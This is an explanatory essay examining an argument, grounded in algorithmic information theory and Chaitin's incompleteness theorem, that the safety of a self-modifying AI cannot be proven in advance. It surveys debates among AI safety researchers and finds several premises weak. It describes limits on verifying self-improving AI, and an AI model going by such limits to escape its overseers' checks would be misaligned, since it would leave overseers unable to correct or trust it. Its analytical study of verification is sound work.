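# Can the safety of a self-modifying AI be proven once it holds more algorithmic information than its creators?

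## What does the argument claim?

Provable AI safety is the project of proving mathematically, before anyone switches an AI on, that it will stay within stated limits. Interest in it grew in the early 2000s among a small group of researchers who worried about self-improvement, in which a program good enough at programming writes a better version of itself, and that version does the same. After enough rounds, the result may be far more capable than its original programmers and may share little code with what they wrote, so they should establish anything they want to be sure of beforehand.

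One argument concludes that nobody can prove in advance that a self-modifying AI will be safe. It uses algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. According to the argument, the AI grows until it contains more information than the people checking it and the mathematics they use, and a small body of mathematics cannot prove a large theorem.

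The researchers who first wanted such a proof used the term "Friendly AI", though "safety" is the more usual word now. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, rather than hostile or uncaring. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) credit him with introducing the term in 2001 and explain it as advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*.

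Supporters of provable safety wanted more than good odds because an AI might be rebuilt many times, with a chance of error each time. In an exchange on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), Matt Mahoney pointed out that the programmers must get it right, then the AI must get it right when it builds a more powerful AI, and so on without a mistake. Michael Wilson, an AI developer, answered that any serious uncertainty compounds with each self-modification and soon makes a probabilistic guarantee useless. He preferred provable Friendliness if it was achievable, with layers of redundancy on top. He would accept probabilities if full proof turned out to be impossibly difficult, but he considered that a downgrade.

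### How much information a program holds

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. "Algorithmic information" is another name for the same quantity. In symbols, with U for the computer that runs the programs:

K(x) = the smallest length of p, over all programs p such that U(p) = x

A string of a million zeros contains almost no algorithmic information, because a short program can print it. The program needs an instruction to print a zero, an instruction to repeat, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write in binary. In a common programming language, it fits on one line of fewer than 20 characters, or under 160 bits.

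If you flip a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the record will almost certainly have no pattern that a program could exploit. The shortest program that outputs it will then be little more than an instruction to print followed by the record itself, about a million bits in all. Counting the possible programs shows why. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one record in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. A string with no description much shorter than itself is called incompressible, and nearly all strings are incompressible.

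K(x) depends on the choice of computer, since a task that takes one instruction on one machine may take fifty on another. The damage is limited, though. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other, given a description of the machine to imitate. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, calls the length of that description the cost of simulation: any program for the other machine becomes a program for the universal one with at most that many bits added. The cost is the same whatever the program outputs. For two universal computers U and V there is therefore a constant c such that, for every string x,

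|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

If c is 50,000 bits, the million zeros and the million coin flips still hold very different amounts of information on both machines. But a claim that one string holds 300 bits and another 400 means nothing until someone specifies which machine is used. The same caution applies to any comparison between the information in an AI and in the people checking it.

The definition doesn't count running time, so a program that runs for a billion years before it prints anything can still be short. K also doesn't measure intelligence or usefulness, though people may read the word "information" that way. Yudkowsky notes in *Complexity and Intelligence* that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity.

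An AI is a program with data attached, so it too is a string and has a complexity. That complexity covers everything needed to reproduce the system exactly, including its code, learned parameters and stored facts. It can't be much larger than the total size of the system's files, because a program can always print them verbatim, and it may be a good deal smaller.

### What a proof of safety would be

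A formal system T is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The last statement is the theorem. A program can check a proof line by line, so a program can also list every theorem of T by running through all possible texts in order of length and printing the last line of each one that passes the check.

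Chaitin uses that second program to measure the information in T. He treats the axioms of a formal system as a program for listing its theorems, so the information in T is the length of the shortest program that produces the list. The number of axioms doesn't matter. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms because its principle of induction supplies a separate one for every property it can express. But a short program generates them all, so Peano arithmetic holds little information in this sense.

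A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. An unsound system might prove that a dangerous program is safe, so its proofs of safety can't be relied on. A verifier is any person, program or formal system that tries to establish that a program is safe. It is sound if it accepts only safe programs. A sound verifier may still reject many safe programs, and one that rejects every program is sound but has no practical use.

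Proving that an AI is safe requires a specification, S, which formally states what behaviour counts as safe. For a program that controls a boiler, S might be that the program never sets the temperature above 80 degrees, whatever its sensors report. For a general AI, S would have to capture something like acting in humanity's interest. Goertzel and Pitt expect much of the difficulty to lie here, and note that moral philosophers have struggled for a long time to formalise human morality. If the proof also depends on the AI's surroundings, somebody has to formalise the physical world too, without a complete theory of physics. According to the information argument, the proof is unattainable even if someone has written down the right S.

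Finally, self-modification can produce a sequence of AIs, starting with A₀, the one people build. When A₀ rewrites its code, or builds a new program and hands over control, the result is its successor A₁, which may produce A₂ in turn. The most ambitious kind of advance proof would show, before A₀ runs, that A₀ and every later version meet S. In a more modest kind, someone, possibly the current AI, would prove each successor safe before it takes over.

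### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The verifiers, meaning the AI's creators together with the formal systems they use, hold a limited amount of algorithmic information.
2. An AI that adds computing power and rewrites its own code comes to hold more algorithmic information than they do.
3. A formal system cannot prove a theorem that contains more information than its axioms.
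4. "This AI is safe" is such a theorem, because it is a statement about the AI and so contains at least as much information as the AI.
5. Therefore no one can prove in advance that the AI is safe.

Suppose, for example, that the verifiers hold 10 million bits, axioms included, and the first version of the AI holds 8 million. The argument doesn't rule out a safety proof at that point. A year later, the AI has acquired more hardware and rewritten much of itself, and it holds 20 million bits. By step 4, the statement that this later AI is safe is a theorem of at least 20 million bits. The axioms contain at most 10 million, so by step 3 they can't prove it. Starting earlier wouldn't help the verifiers, because they had no more than 10 million bits then either.

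The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the premises are different kinds of claims and need different tests. Two of them, that verifiers are limited and that a self-modifying AI outgrows them, are about people and machines. Another, the limit on what axioms can prove, is a claim of pure mathematics and is either a theorem or not. Step 4 connects the two kinds by turning a fact about the size of a machine into a fact about the size of a sentence. The argument needs this step because, if the information in a statement about a program were something other than the information in the program, the 20 million bits in the example would not enter the calculation.

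The conclusion is also limited to proof. An AI might be entirely safe even if its safety cannot be proven, just as a true statement of arithmetic may have no proof from a given set of axioms. The five steps do not rule out testing, monitoring or a well-founded estimate of the odds. If the argument is right, it would rule out the kind of certainty that Wilson hoped for.

### Where the argument comes from

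The argument's mathematical premise comes from Chaitin. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements neither proven nor refuted. By Chaitin's account, mathematicians were first shocked by this and then almost completely ignored it, perhaps because the unprovable statements seemed so unusual. He wanted to measure incompleteness by finding how many bits of axioms are needed to obtain a given set of theorems. Under some circumstances, he wrote, one can reason that theorems containing t bits of information do not follow from axioms containing fewer than t. His leading example is that proving a particular string of n bits is random, meaning incompressible, takes about n bits of axioms.

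Chaitin's wording is more careful than step 3, which omits his qualification about "circumstances". He thought mathematicians should feel free to adopt new axioms when they need them, much as physicists do, and he didn't see the result as a reason for pessimism.

Chaitin later gave the idea its best-known form, saying that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. People discussing self-improving AI online have used the same image, with kilograms instead of pounds, to support both hopeful and pessimistic conclusions. In the hopeful version, an agent starts as a 10 kg program and learns another 10 kg of facts about the world. It can then prove things about how a 12 kg agent would behave. Once it is satisfied that the 12 kg agent is trustworthy, it hands over what it has learned and shuts down, and the new agent goes on learning. One objection is that an agent able to prove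 all this about the 12 kg program must already be the stronger of the two, so the swap gains it nothing. The reply was that the heavier program would compress its data better and so learn faster from the same evidence. The proposal was only a sketch, but it compares the weights of programs and axioms to reach a recipe for safe growth, while the five-step argument uses the same comparison to reach an impossibility.

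Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reached a pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. His blog post "Unprovability of Friendly AI", dated 15 September 2006, started a debate with Yudkowsky, which Hibbard summarises in *Open Source AI*. Legg offered a proof that no one can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that an AI keeps its friendly intentions as it evolves, not what it can achieve. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that intentions have to be carried out in the physical world, so a proof that an AI keeps to some constraint on its intentions must include a proof that it can achieve that constraint in practice.

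As Hibbard reports it, this reasoning locates the obstacle in what the AI can accomplish and does not compare the AI with its creators. On one reading of Legg's sketch, the difficulty came from requiring a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe, because such a proof includes a proof that the AI is powerful, which incompleteness blocks. Proving only "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe" would not run into the same difficulty. The sketch did not hold up, but Legg published a related theorem that year about programs that predict sequences, in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), and drew from it a limit on the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general.

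Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI system at the time, shared the conclusion without relying on the theorem. They thought guaranteed Friendliness was unachievable because strong certainty about beings far more intelligent than ourselves seemed implausible, which is close to the intuition behind steps 1 and 2. They said they would love to be proven wrong, and looked for ways to improve the odds of Friendliness instead.

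*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is a recent attempt at a formal impossibility result. It claims that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI in a way that is at once infallible, complete and tractable. It also covers the case this argument is about, in which a certified system begins to modify itself. For the fixed system, it relies on older theorems about what algorithms and formal systems cannot decide, including Gödel's, and not on a comparison of how much information the AI and its verifiers hold. Refuting either the five-step argument or the paper's claim would therefore not refute the other.

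Two replies to the argument do not dispute any single premise. One is that the problem, if it exists, is the same for every AI architecture, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. The other is that the argument depends on whether algorithmic information theory, which assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, applies to finite physical machines at all. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, made a similar point about the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will ever stop. That problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory.

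## Does an AI's algorithmic information grow when it adds compute or rewrites its code?

The argument's second premise is wrong by a huge margin for a program that receives no outside input. Such a program could run for 3,000 years at a billion steps a second, rewriting itself the whole time, and gain fewer than 100 bits beyond a small fixed overhead. An AI that reads data from the world can gain far more, but that growth comes from the data.

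### A program running alone

Suppose A₀ runs on a deterministic computer, one where each step follows entirely from the step before, and receives no input. Let A_t be everything in the machine after t steps, including whatever the code has become by then. Anyone who has A₀ and the number t can obtain A_t by running A₀ for t steps. That gives a recipe for a program that outputs A_t. It has three parts:

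1. the shortest program that outputs A₀, together with the design of the computer it runs on, which takes K(A₀) bits;
2. the shortest program that outputs the number t, which takes K(t) bits;
3. a fixed routine that runs the other two, simulates the computer for t steps and prints the result, which takes c bits, whatever the AI and whatever the value of t.

(The parts fit together without extra punctuation if each program marks its own end, which is a common convention.) The shortest program for A_t can't be longer than this one, so

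K(A_t) ≤ K(A₀) + K(t) + c

This is a special case of a general rule, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Up to the constant c, applying a fixed procedure f to an object x can't add more information than it takes to describe f. Here the procedure is "run for t steps", and only t varies.

Running for up to 10^20 steps adds under 100 bits, because the step count takes at most 67 binary digits to write and about 14 more to mark where it ends. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) uses an estimate of 10^123 steps for the universe since the Big Bang, and finds that a deterministic system would have produced about 400 bits in that time. The AI in the earlier example added 12 million bits in a year. To gain that many by running alone, it would need a step count more than 3.6 million decimal digits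 long.

Rewriting doesn't change the sum, because the t steps already include each rewrite. A 2008 mailing-list thread, *A model of RSI*, contains a different argument for the same point. Mahoney started the thread with a draft paper on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Denis (2008) objected that a program and its data sit in the same memory, so a program that rewrites itself does nothing that an ordinary program doesn't do when it changes its data. Mahoney conceded that code and data can't be told apart.

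Mahoney also had a version of the bound that counts rewrites instead of steps. According to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the first program and the number n are enough to reproduce it. An AI that rewrote itself every second for a billion years would need 55 bits to record the count.

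Extra computing power also adds little algorithmic information. A processor that is a million times faster runs a million times as many steps in the same period, which makes the step count t about 20 bits longer. Blank memory adds only the bits needed to state how much there is and when it was added. Any software or stored files that come with new hardware are outside data and need separate treatment.

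The bound is only an upper limit, and an AI can also lose information, for instance by deleting its files. In a system whose steps can all be undone, this loss is limited too. According to *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017), the complexity of such a system's whole state can fall by no more than the number of bits needed to specify the elapsed time, plus a constant.

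A part can, however, hold more information than the whole. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case in *Complexity and Intelligence*, his 2008 essay on whether a mind can improve itself. A program that simulates the entire universe might need only the laws of physics, which he guesses take perhaps 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth also needs the Earth's location, which takes enormously more bits in a big enough universe. A successor is part of the machine's memory, but it can't escape the bound this way in a run of realistic length. Its starting position and length are enough to pick it out, and each takes under 100 bits if there are at most 10^20 memory cells.

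### Where growth does come from

Now let the AI read. Write d for a complete record of everything it takes in, including when each item arrived. Reproducing A_t now requires d as well, and the bound becomes

K(A_t) ≤ K(A₀) + K(t) + K(d) + c

A gigabyte of incompressible input can add as many as 8 billion bits of algorithmic information, which is 400 times the size of the 20-million-bit AI in the example. Most real data can be compressed, so a gigabyte usually adds less. The AI also has to keep what it reads. If it reads a gigabyte and stores only a one-line summary, it gains at most the information in that line.

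The same accounting applies to a neural network. Training produces its learned parameters, or weights, so they can contain no more information than the training data, the training code and any random choices combined. A large file of weights may therefore contain much less information than its size suggests. Finzi and colleagues make this point about large models trained on relatively little data, and they measure the information in such models by encoding the training process instead of the weights.

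Randomness counts as data if it comes from a physical source such as electronic noise. Most programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An AI that makes a billion "random" changes to itself from a 256-bit seed gains at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished purposeful changes from purposeless ones. Changes that follow a compact criterion can be described by stating the criterion. A few million truly random edits have no such summary, so they raise the complexity fastest.

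An AI could therefore easily satisfy the second premise without improving itself. If it did nothing but save radio static to disk, it would soon hold more algorithmic information than any formal system its creators might use.

Mahoney wanted a self-improving AI to be a closed program. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulated environment where agents improve themselves without outside information on how to do it. In the later thread, he proposed making this condition part of the definition, which excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. Under his definition, the second premise is false, apart from the few bits for t.

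A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay thought it obviously silly to argue about self-improvement in closed systems, because humans and AIs receive sensory input and nobody claims they must improve without it. That is true of real AI systems. Another commenter argued that even a sealed box might not be closed in the required sense, because if chaotic processes amplify quantum noise, new information appears everywhere all the time. But digital computers are built to suppress such noise, so a program gains no information from it unless an error occurs or the program samples the noise deliberately.

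### Does a better AI need more information?

Before anyone used the growth bound against this premise, people used it to argue that self-improvement is impossible. They reasoned that a closed system can't increase its complexity, so an AI can't make itself smarter. Yudkowsky wrote his essay against that argument. He accepted the mathematics but denied that it had anything to do with ability.

His main example is an artificial evolution that simulates 10^44 organisms, an estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner may have very intricate biology, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program that specifies the tournament, give or take a constant. He then imagines a short program that generates a simulated universe containing a civilisation spread over many galaxies. That civilisation would be far more capable than the programmer,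 even though it might hold 400 bits and the programmer holds vastly more, because specifying one particular human brain takes a great deal of information.

The claim he was attacking was based on a real theorem, which shows that a program's size limits which halting problems it can settle. He replied that a limit on small programs doesn't mean a bigger program does more, since swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would also make a program more complex without making it more capable.

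A Twitter user called atroyn later made the same argument. The reply post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of it. Atroyn defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. On this view, a more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, K. To improve itself, a program p₁ would have to output a program p₂ with a higher K, which atroyn took to be a contradiction.

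A program can't output another whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant, so atroyn was nearly right about that step. The post disputes the link between better prediction and greater complexity. An ideal reasoner that starts from a simple rule for weighing hypotheses and updates correctly on what it sees can be quite a short program. A bad reasoner can take any amount of information to describe, because the description has to include all its particular mistakes. One commenter compared a program that stores a hundred measurements of a ball's path over the Moon and draws straight lines between them with a program that stores the equation of a parabola. The second predicts better and can easily be shorter.

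Another commenter tried to defend atroyn's argument by assuming that p₁ is already the shortest program that predicts as well as it does, so any better predictor would have to be longer. The reply was that an AI written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program that predicts as well as it does, so it can improve without growing. I think that settles the exchange for any AI people are likely to build. However, as one commenter noted, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex, a theorem Legg published in 2006.

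In the most relevant reply, a commenter compares AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself, after one game of self-play and after 10^20 games. The source code is the same apart from the few characters that give the number of games, so the two versions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. But the second is a much better opponent for someone who wants to play Go now. The commenter agreed with atroyn on one point. If someone flips a coin and hides it, you can't find out how it landed by building a more intelligent successor, because somebody has to look at the coin.

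### What computing does increase

Something changes over those 10^20 games, and Kolmogorov complexity misses it because it ignores running time. Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth measures the time. The depth of a string x is the least time that any program needs to output x, counting only programs that are close to the shortest possible:

depth_s(x) = the smallest running time of p, over all programs p such that U(p) = x and p has at most K(x) + s bits

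Allowing s extra bits keeps the depth from depending on one unusually short but slow program. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program contains them and prints them. A table of the best move in every chess position with six pieces or fewer is deep, unless someone finds a shortcut. A short program can produce the table from the rules by exhaustive search, but the search takes a long time, and a program that avoids the search apparently has to contain much of the table.

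Under Bennett's slow growth law for depth, as stated in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Depth therefore takes time to build up. This fits the AlphaZero case, where long self-play can make the result deeper while adding almost nothing to K.

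Leonid Levin's time-penalised complexity, Kt, combines length and time in one number:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p) + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p such that U(p) = x

Suppose the program for the chess table is 100,000 bits long and takes 10^15 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 10^15 is about 50, so Kt for the table is at most 100,050, even if the table itself fills a trillion bits. Kt does rise with computing, but each doubling of the running time adds only one bit, and even 10^20 steps add fewer than 200 bits beyond the fixed overhead. Switching from K to Kt therefore does almost nothing to save the second premise.

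A stricter time limit changes the result. Resource-bounded complexity counts only programs that finish within a stated time. If that time is too short to replay AlphaZero's training, the shortest program that qualifies may have to contain most of the finished weights, in which case the training created a lot of information by this measure. Finzi and colleagues develop a related measure for observers with limited computing power. They divide the information such an observer finds in data into a random part and a structured part that it can learn, called epiplexity. They prove that when a secure pseudorandom generator stretches k bits into n, the random part grows by almost n − k bits for any observer limited to reasonably fast methods.

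Another experiment tested whether computing can create structure. It started with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and applied a simple rule 48 times. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Language models were then trained to predict the final row from the first. They learned the pattern for rule 15 almost at once, so there was little information of either kind. They couldn't predict the rows produced by rule 30. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly during training, a sign of structure that takes work to learn. The three rules are about equally short and the runs used the same amount of computing, so computing can create structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, but it doesn't always do so.

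The same condition seems to apply to self-play in language models. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to argue that the training data a model makes for itself must be neither too simple nor too hard for it.

### In what sense can an AI outgrow its creators?

An AI can outgrow its creators in depth, or in how much it can work out in a day. They may be unable to repeat its calculations in the time they have, by hand or even on their own computers. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to check the AI, but a shortage of time doesn't increase either of the numbers that the argument's third premise compares, which are the number of bits in a theorem and the number of bits in the axioms.

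In algorithmic information, the AI can outgrow its creators by taking in data or physical randomness. This version of the second premise survives, and for a system that reads large parts of the internet it is quite plausible, at least if the comparison is with the axioms and notes the creators use. (If it is with the creators' entire brains, the answer is much less clear, given how many bits it takes to specify a brain.)

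The creators can also record what the AI reads. If they keep A₀, the complete record d and the step count t, a short fixed program can reproduce A_t from them. The AI then holds at most a constant amount more algorithmic information than they do. A gigabyte a day for ten years comes to under four terabytes, which fits on one hard disk, so storage needn't be an obstacle. But the record must be complete, including arrival times and any physical random numbers, and it would have a gap if the AI got data through an unlogged connection.

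People can hold the record without understanding it. The record also exists only once the data d have arrived, so anyone who wants a proof before the AI is switched on would have to prove that the AI stays safe whatever d turns out to be.

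## What does Chaitin's theorem say a formal system cannot prove?

Chaitin's theorem is about statements of the form "this particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than n". Every sound formal system has a limit on n above which it can prove no such statement, even though the statement is true of nearly all sufficiently long strings. The argument's third premise makes a much broader claim, that a formal system cannot prove any theorem containing more information than its axioms. Taken literally, that is false, as Chaitin eventually conceded.

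### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a sound formal system that can do basic arithmetic. Then there is a number L, which depends on T and on the choice of universal computer, such that

T proves no statement of the form "K(s) > L", for any specific string s.

Upper bounds don't have this problem. To prove that K(s) is at most 500, you write down a 500-bit program and trace its steps until it prints s. A lower bound is harder because you have to prove that no shorter program prints s. Some of those programs never stop, and T may be unable to prove that they run forever.

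T can also prove that complex strings exist, because it can carry out the counting argument from earlier. But T can't prove that any specific string is complex.

The proof uses a program that searches for exactly the kind of theorem in question. Pick a value for L and write a program that does the following:

1. go through all possible texts in order of length, and check whether each one is a valid proof in T;
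2. whenever a text passes, check whether its last line has the form "K(s) > L" for some specific string s;
3. at the first such proof, print s and stop.

Suppose the search routine, including the axioms and rules of T, takes 30,000 bits. The program also needs the number L and a few bits to connect it to the routine. If L is 30,100, it takes 15 bits to write in binary, and 50 bits should be plenty for the connection. The whole program is then 30,065 bits long.

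Suppose T did prove that some string has a complexity greater than 30,100. The program would find the first such proof and print its string, s. A program of 30,065 bits would then output s, so K(s) would be at most 30,065. But T is sound, so K(s) would also be greater than 30,100, which is a contradiction. T therefore has no such proof, and the program searches forever.

The mathematician John Baez gives the general condition on L. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, requires only that the program be shorter than L. With b for the length of the search routine and j for the connecting bits, that means

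b + log₂(L) + j < L

Some L always satisfies this, because the logarithm of L grows far more slowly than L does.

Chaitin based the proof on Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than a hundred characters" has fewer than a hundred characters itself, yet it seems to define the number. Chaitin's version replaces "define" with "prove in T to be complex", and the paradox disappears because the search for such a proof can fail.

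Chaitin's theorem requires a formal system to be consistent, but not sound. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states it for any consistent system T whose theorems a program can list and which contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication. Consistency is enough because Robinson arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that halts. If T proved "K(s) > L" when s had a program of length L or less, T could also prove that this program outputs s, so T would be inconsistent.

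The same paper shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable L from a description of T. But no algorithm can take any such T and produce a specific string whose complexity exceeds that L. Coin flips can produce one. If L is 30,100 and you record a million flips, the record's complexity is almost certainly far above L, though T can never prove it.

### How large is L?

For ordinary mathematics, L is surprisingly small. Baez asked a programmer friend, Bruce Smith, to estimate it for Peano arithmetic and C. Smith suggested using a language like Python instead, because C assumes a machine of fixed, finite size. He thought the hardest part of the search program would be checking proofs, which would take at most a few dozen rules with a few lines of code each. The whole program might take a few hundred lines, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression. L would then also be a few thousand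 bytes, or perhaps less.

This is an informed guess by someone who didn't write the program, but it roughly agrees with a bound Chaitin worked out for a version of LISP. If a LISP program of N bits can encode the axioms, then L is at most N + 2,359 bits. Since 2,359 bits is about 295 bytes, most of L comes from the axioms. The guess and Chaitin's formula both give upper bounds, and Baez notes that finding the smallest L that works may be impossible.

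If the limit for Peano arithmetic is about 5,000 bytes, or 40,000 bits, then Peano arithmetic can't prove that a particular record of a million coin flips has a complexity above 40,000 bits, although its complexity is almost certainly within 21 bits of a million. Similarly, a particular AI's files may hold 20 million bits of algorithmic information, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that they hold more than 40,000.

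Baez quotes fellow mathematician Allen Knutson, who compared the theorem to "driving to the edge of the universe and finding a wall". Baez would like to see a program of a few kilobytes that produces a video of the whole history of the universe, from the big bang to someone writing that program. Nobody can prove that such a program is impossible, although Baez can't prove that it's possible either.

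L limits what T can prove about complexity, but complexity itself has no limit. Even when L is small, most complicated things have no short program.

### Does L measure the strength of a formal system?

L is roughly the information in the axioms plus a constant, but it is not necessarily a measure of how much a formal system can prove. Chaitin (1982) argued in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* that the information-theoretic approach makes incompleteness look natural and widespread instead of pathological. The statements "K(s) > L" support that view, because nearly all of them are true for long strings and T proves none of them.

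In 1974, Chaitin also proved a positive result, in which the number of bits in the axioms closely matches what they can prove. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually stop, and add to T a single axiom stating this number, which takes about n + 1 bits to write down. You can then run all the programs side by side until h of them have stopped, and conclude that the others never will. This also gives you the complexity of every string that a program of up to n bits can print, and proves that every other string has a complexity above n. The proofs are enormously long, but Chaitin showed that no set of axioms much shorter than n bits could prove the same results.

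Other axioms of the same size are far less useful. Toss a coin a million times, call the record s, and add the axiom "K(s) > 999,000" to Peano arithmetic. The chance that this axiom is false is less than 1 in 2^999. The new system has almost a million more bits in its axioms, and it proves a lower bound on complexity about 25 times higher than the old limit of 40,000. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) found such axioms nearly useless for proving anything else new. If you choose a statement that Peano arithmetic can't prove before tossing the coin, the chance that the axiom will let you prove it is no greater than the 1 in 2^999 risk of error you accepted when you added the axiom.

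The number of bits in a set of axioms doesn't determine how much of interest can be proved from them. A million bits of axioms can be enough to settle which programs of up to a million bits ever stop, or they can settle almost nothing that anyone wanted to know.

Bienvenu and colleagues did find some uses for such axioms. Adding random ones may make some proofs much shorter. Adding every true statement of the form "K(s) > n" produces a system that proves every true statement that a mechanically checkable property holds for all whole numbers. But no program can list all those axioms, so the result isn't a formal system in the sense used here.

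L also depends on the programming language, and the effect can be extreme. Bienvenu and colleagues mention a second proof of Chaitin's theorem that shows why. A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code, so we can write a program Z that searches the theorems of T for one that says "Z does not print s", for any string s, and prints that s as soon as it finds one. If T is sound, it has no such theorem, because Z would find it and print s, making the theorem false. For any given string, T therefore can't rule out that Z prints it, so T can't prove that the string's complexity is greater than the length of Z.

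If T is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which proves far more than Peano arithmetic, we can design a programming language with a one-byte command that runs Z. In this language, L is at most 8 bits for set theory. It is also at most 8 bits for Peano arithmetic, because the weaker system can't prove anything about Z that the stronger one can't. This language is an odd choice, which is why Baez restricts his estimate to "reasonable" ones. But if L measured a system's strength, changing the programming language shouldn't hide the large difference between these two systems.

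Logicians have criticised Chaitin's interpretation for decades. An early critic, van Lambalgen (1989), accepted the theorem but concluded in *Algorithmic information theory* that the complexity of the axioms is not a good measure of information. He wrote that "Chaitin's mathematics does not support his philosophical conclusions".

The dispute continued in March 2001 on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Shipman (2001), in *Chaitin and Incompleteness*, defended Chaitin's approach as by far the easiest way to establish incompleteness, and considered it an important insight that a theory's strength ultimately depends on its algorithmic information. Panu Raatikainen, who had published a critique in 1998, strongly disagreed. He thought it easier to show directly that provability and truth are not the same, and pointed out that a rigorous version of Chaitin's proof needs a lot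 of technical machinery. A week earlier, Raatikainen (2001), in *Chaitin*, had told the list about a short e-mail exchange with Chaitin on the critique, and said he found Chaitin's reply unsatisfying and inconsistent with the facts of computability theory.

Shipman may be right that Chaitin's proof is the easiest, but the coin-flip axioms are hard to reconcile with his claim about strength.

### Theorems heavier than their axioms

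By 1982 Chaitin had dropped his earlier qualification about "circumstances". He wrote that one can argue that a theorem can't follow from axioms that contain less information than the theorem does. The argument about AI uses this version.

Counterexamples are easy to find. Let x be a random number a billion bits long. Robinson arithmetic has an axiom that adding zero to any number leaves it unchanged, so it proves "x + 0 = x", with all billion bits of x written out. This theorem holds about a billion bits of information, because a much shorter program that printed it could be adapted to print x, and a random number has no such program. If the axioms hold 40,000 bits, the theorem holds 25,000 times as much information as they do, which in Chaitin's image is a 250,000-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms.

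The theorem in that example is just one case of a law that holds for every number, but Peano arithmetic can also prove facts that depend on the particular x. For example, it settles whether x has an even number of ones, with a proof that goes through the digits one at a time. The proof is very long, but the method behind it fits in a few lines. The same is true of any other property of x that a program can check in a finite time.

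Such theorems are typical. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, give the example "n + 1 = 1 + n", whose complexity has no upper bound as n ranges over the whole numbers. Don Fallis had made the general point in 1996. T has infinitely many theorems, but fewer than 2^N of them can have a complexity below N bits, because there are fewer than 2^N programs shorter than N bits. So for any N, all but finitely many of T's theorems have a complexity of at least N bits.

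The extra information comes from whoever asks the question. A short program can list every theorem of the form "x + 0 = x", so the list holds very little information. Picking out the one theorem about a particular billion-bit number takes a billion bits. Yudkowsky similarly gives the example that picking out the Earth takes more information than simulating the whole universe.

It helps to compare three statements about the same random x:

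- x + 0 = x
- K(x) is at most 1,000,100,000
- K(x) is greater than 40,000

All three statements contain x and hold about a billion bits of information. Peano arithmetic proves the first two. The third is almost certainly true but unprovable. It is unprovable because of what it asserts about x, not because of the amount of information it holds, which is nearly the same in all three.

*On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) quotes a similar diagnosis from Raatikainen's 1998 critique. Raatikainen thought the image of ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem compared two different kinds of quantity. The ten pounds are the complexity of the axioms as a text, but in the result Chaitin actually proved, the twenty pounds are the complexity that the twenty-pound theorem attributes to some other object.

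A statement can also be unprovable without holding much information. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system T with enough arithmetic can't prove the statement "T is consistent". A short program can write that statement from a description of T, so the statement holds at most a constant amount more information than T's axioms. In 2010 Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz derived Gödel's theorem from Chaitin's, and Baez gives an informal version of their proof.

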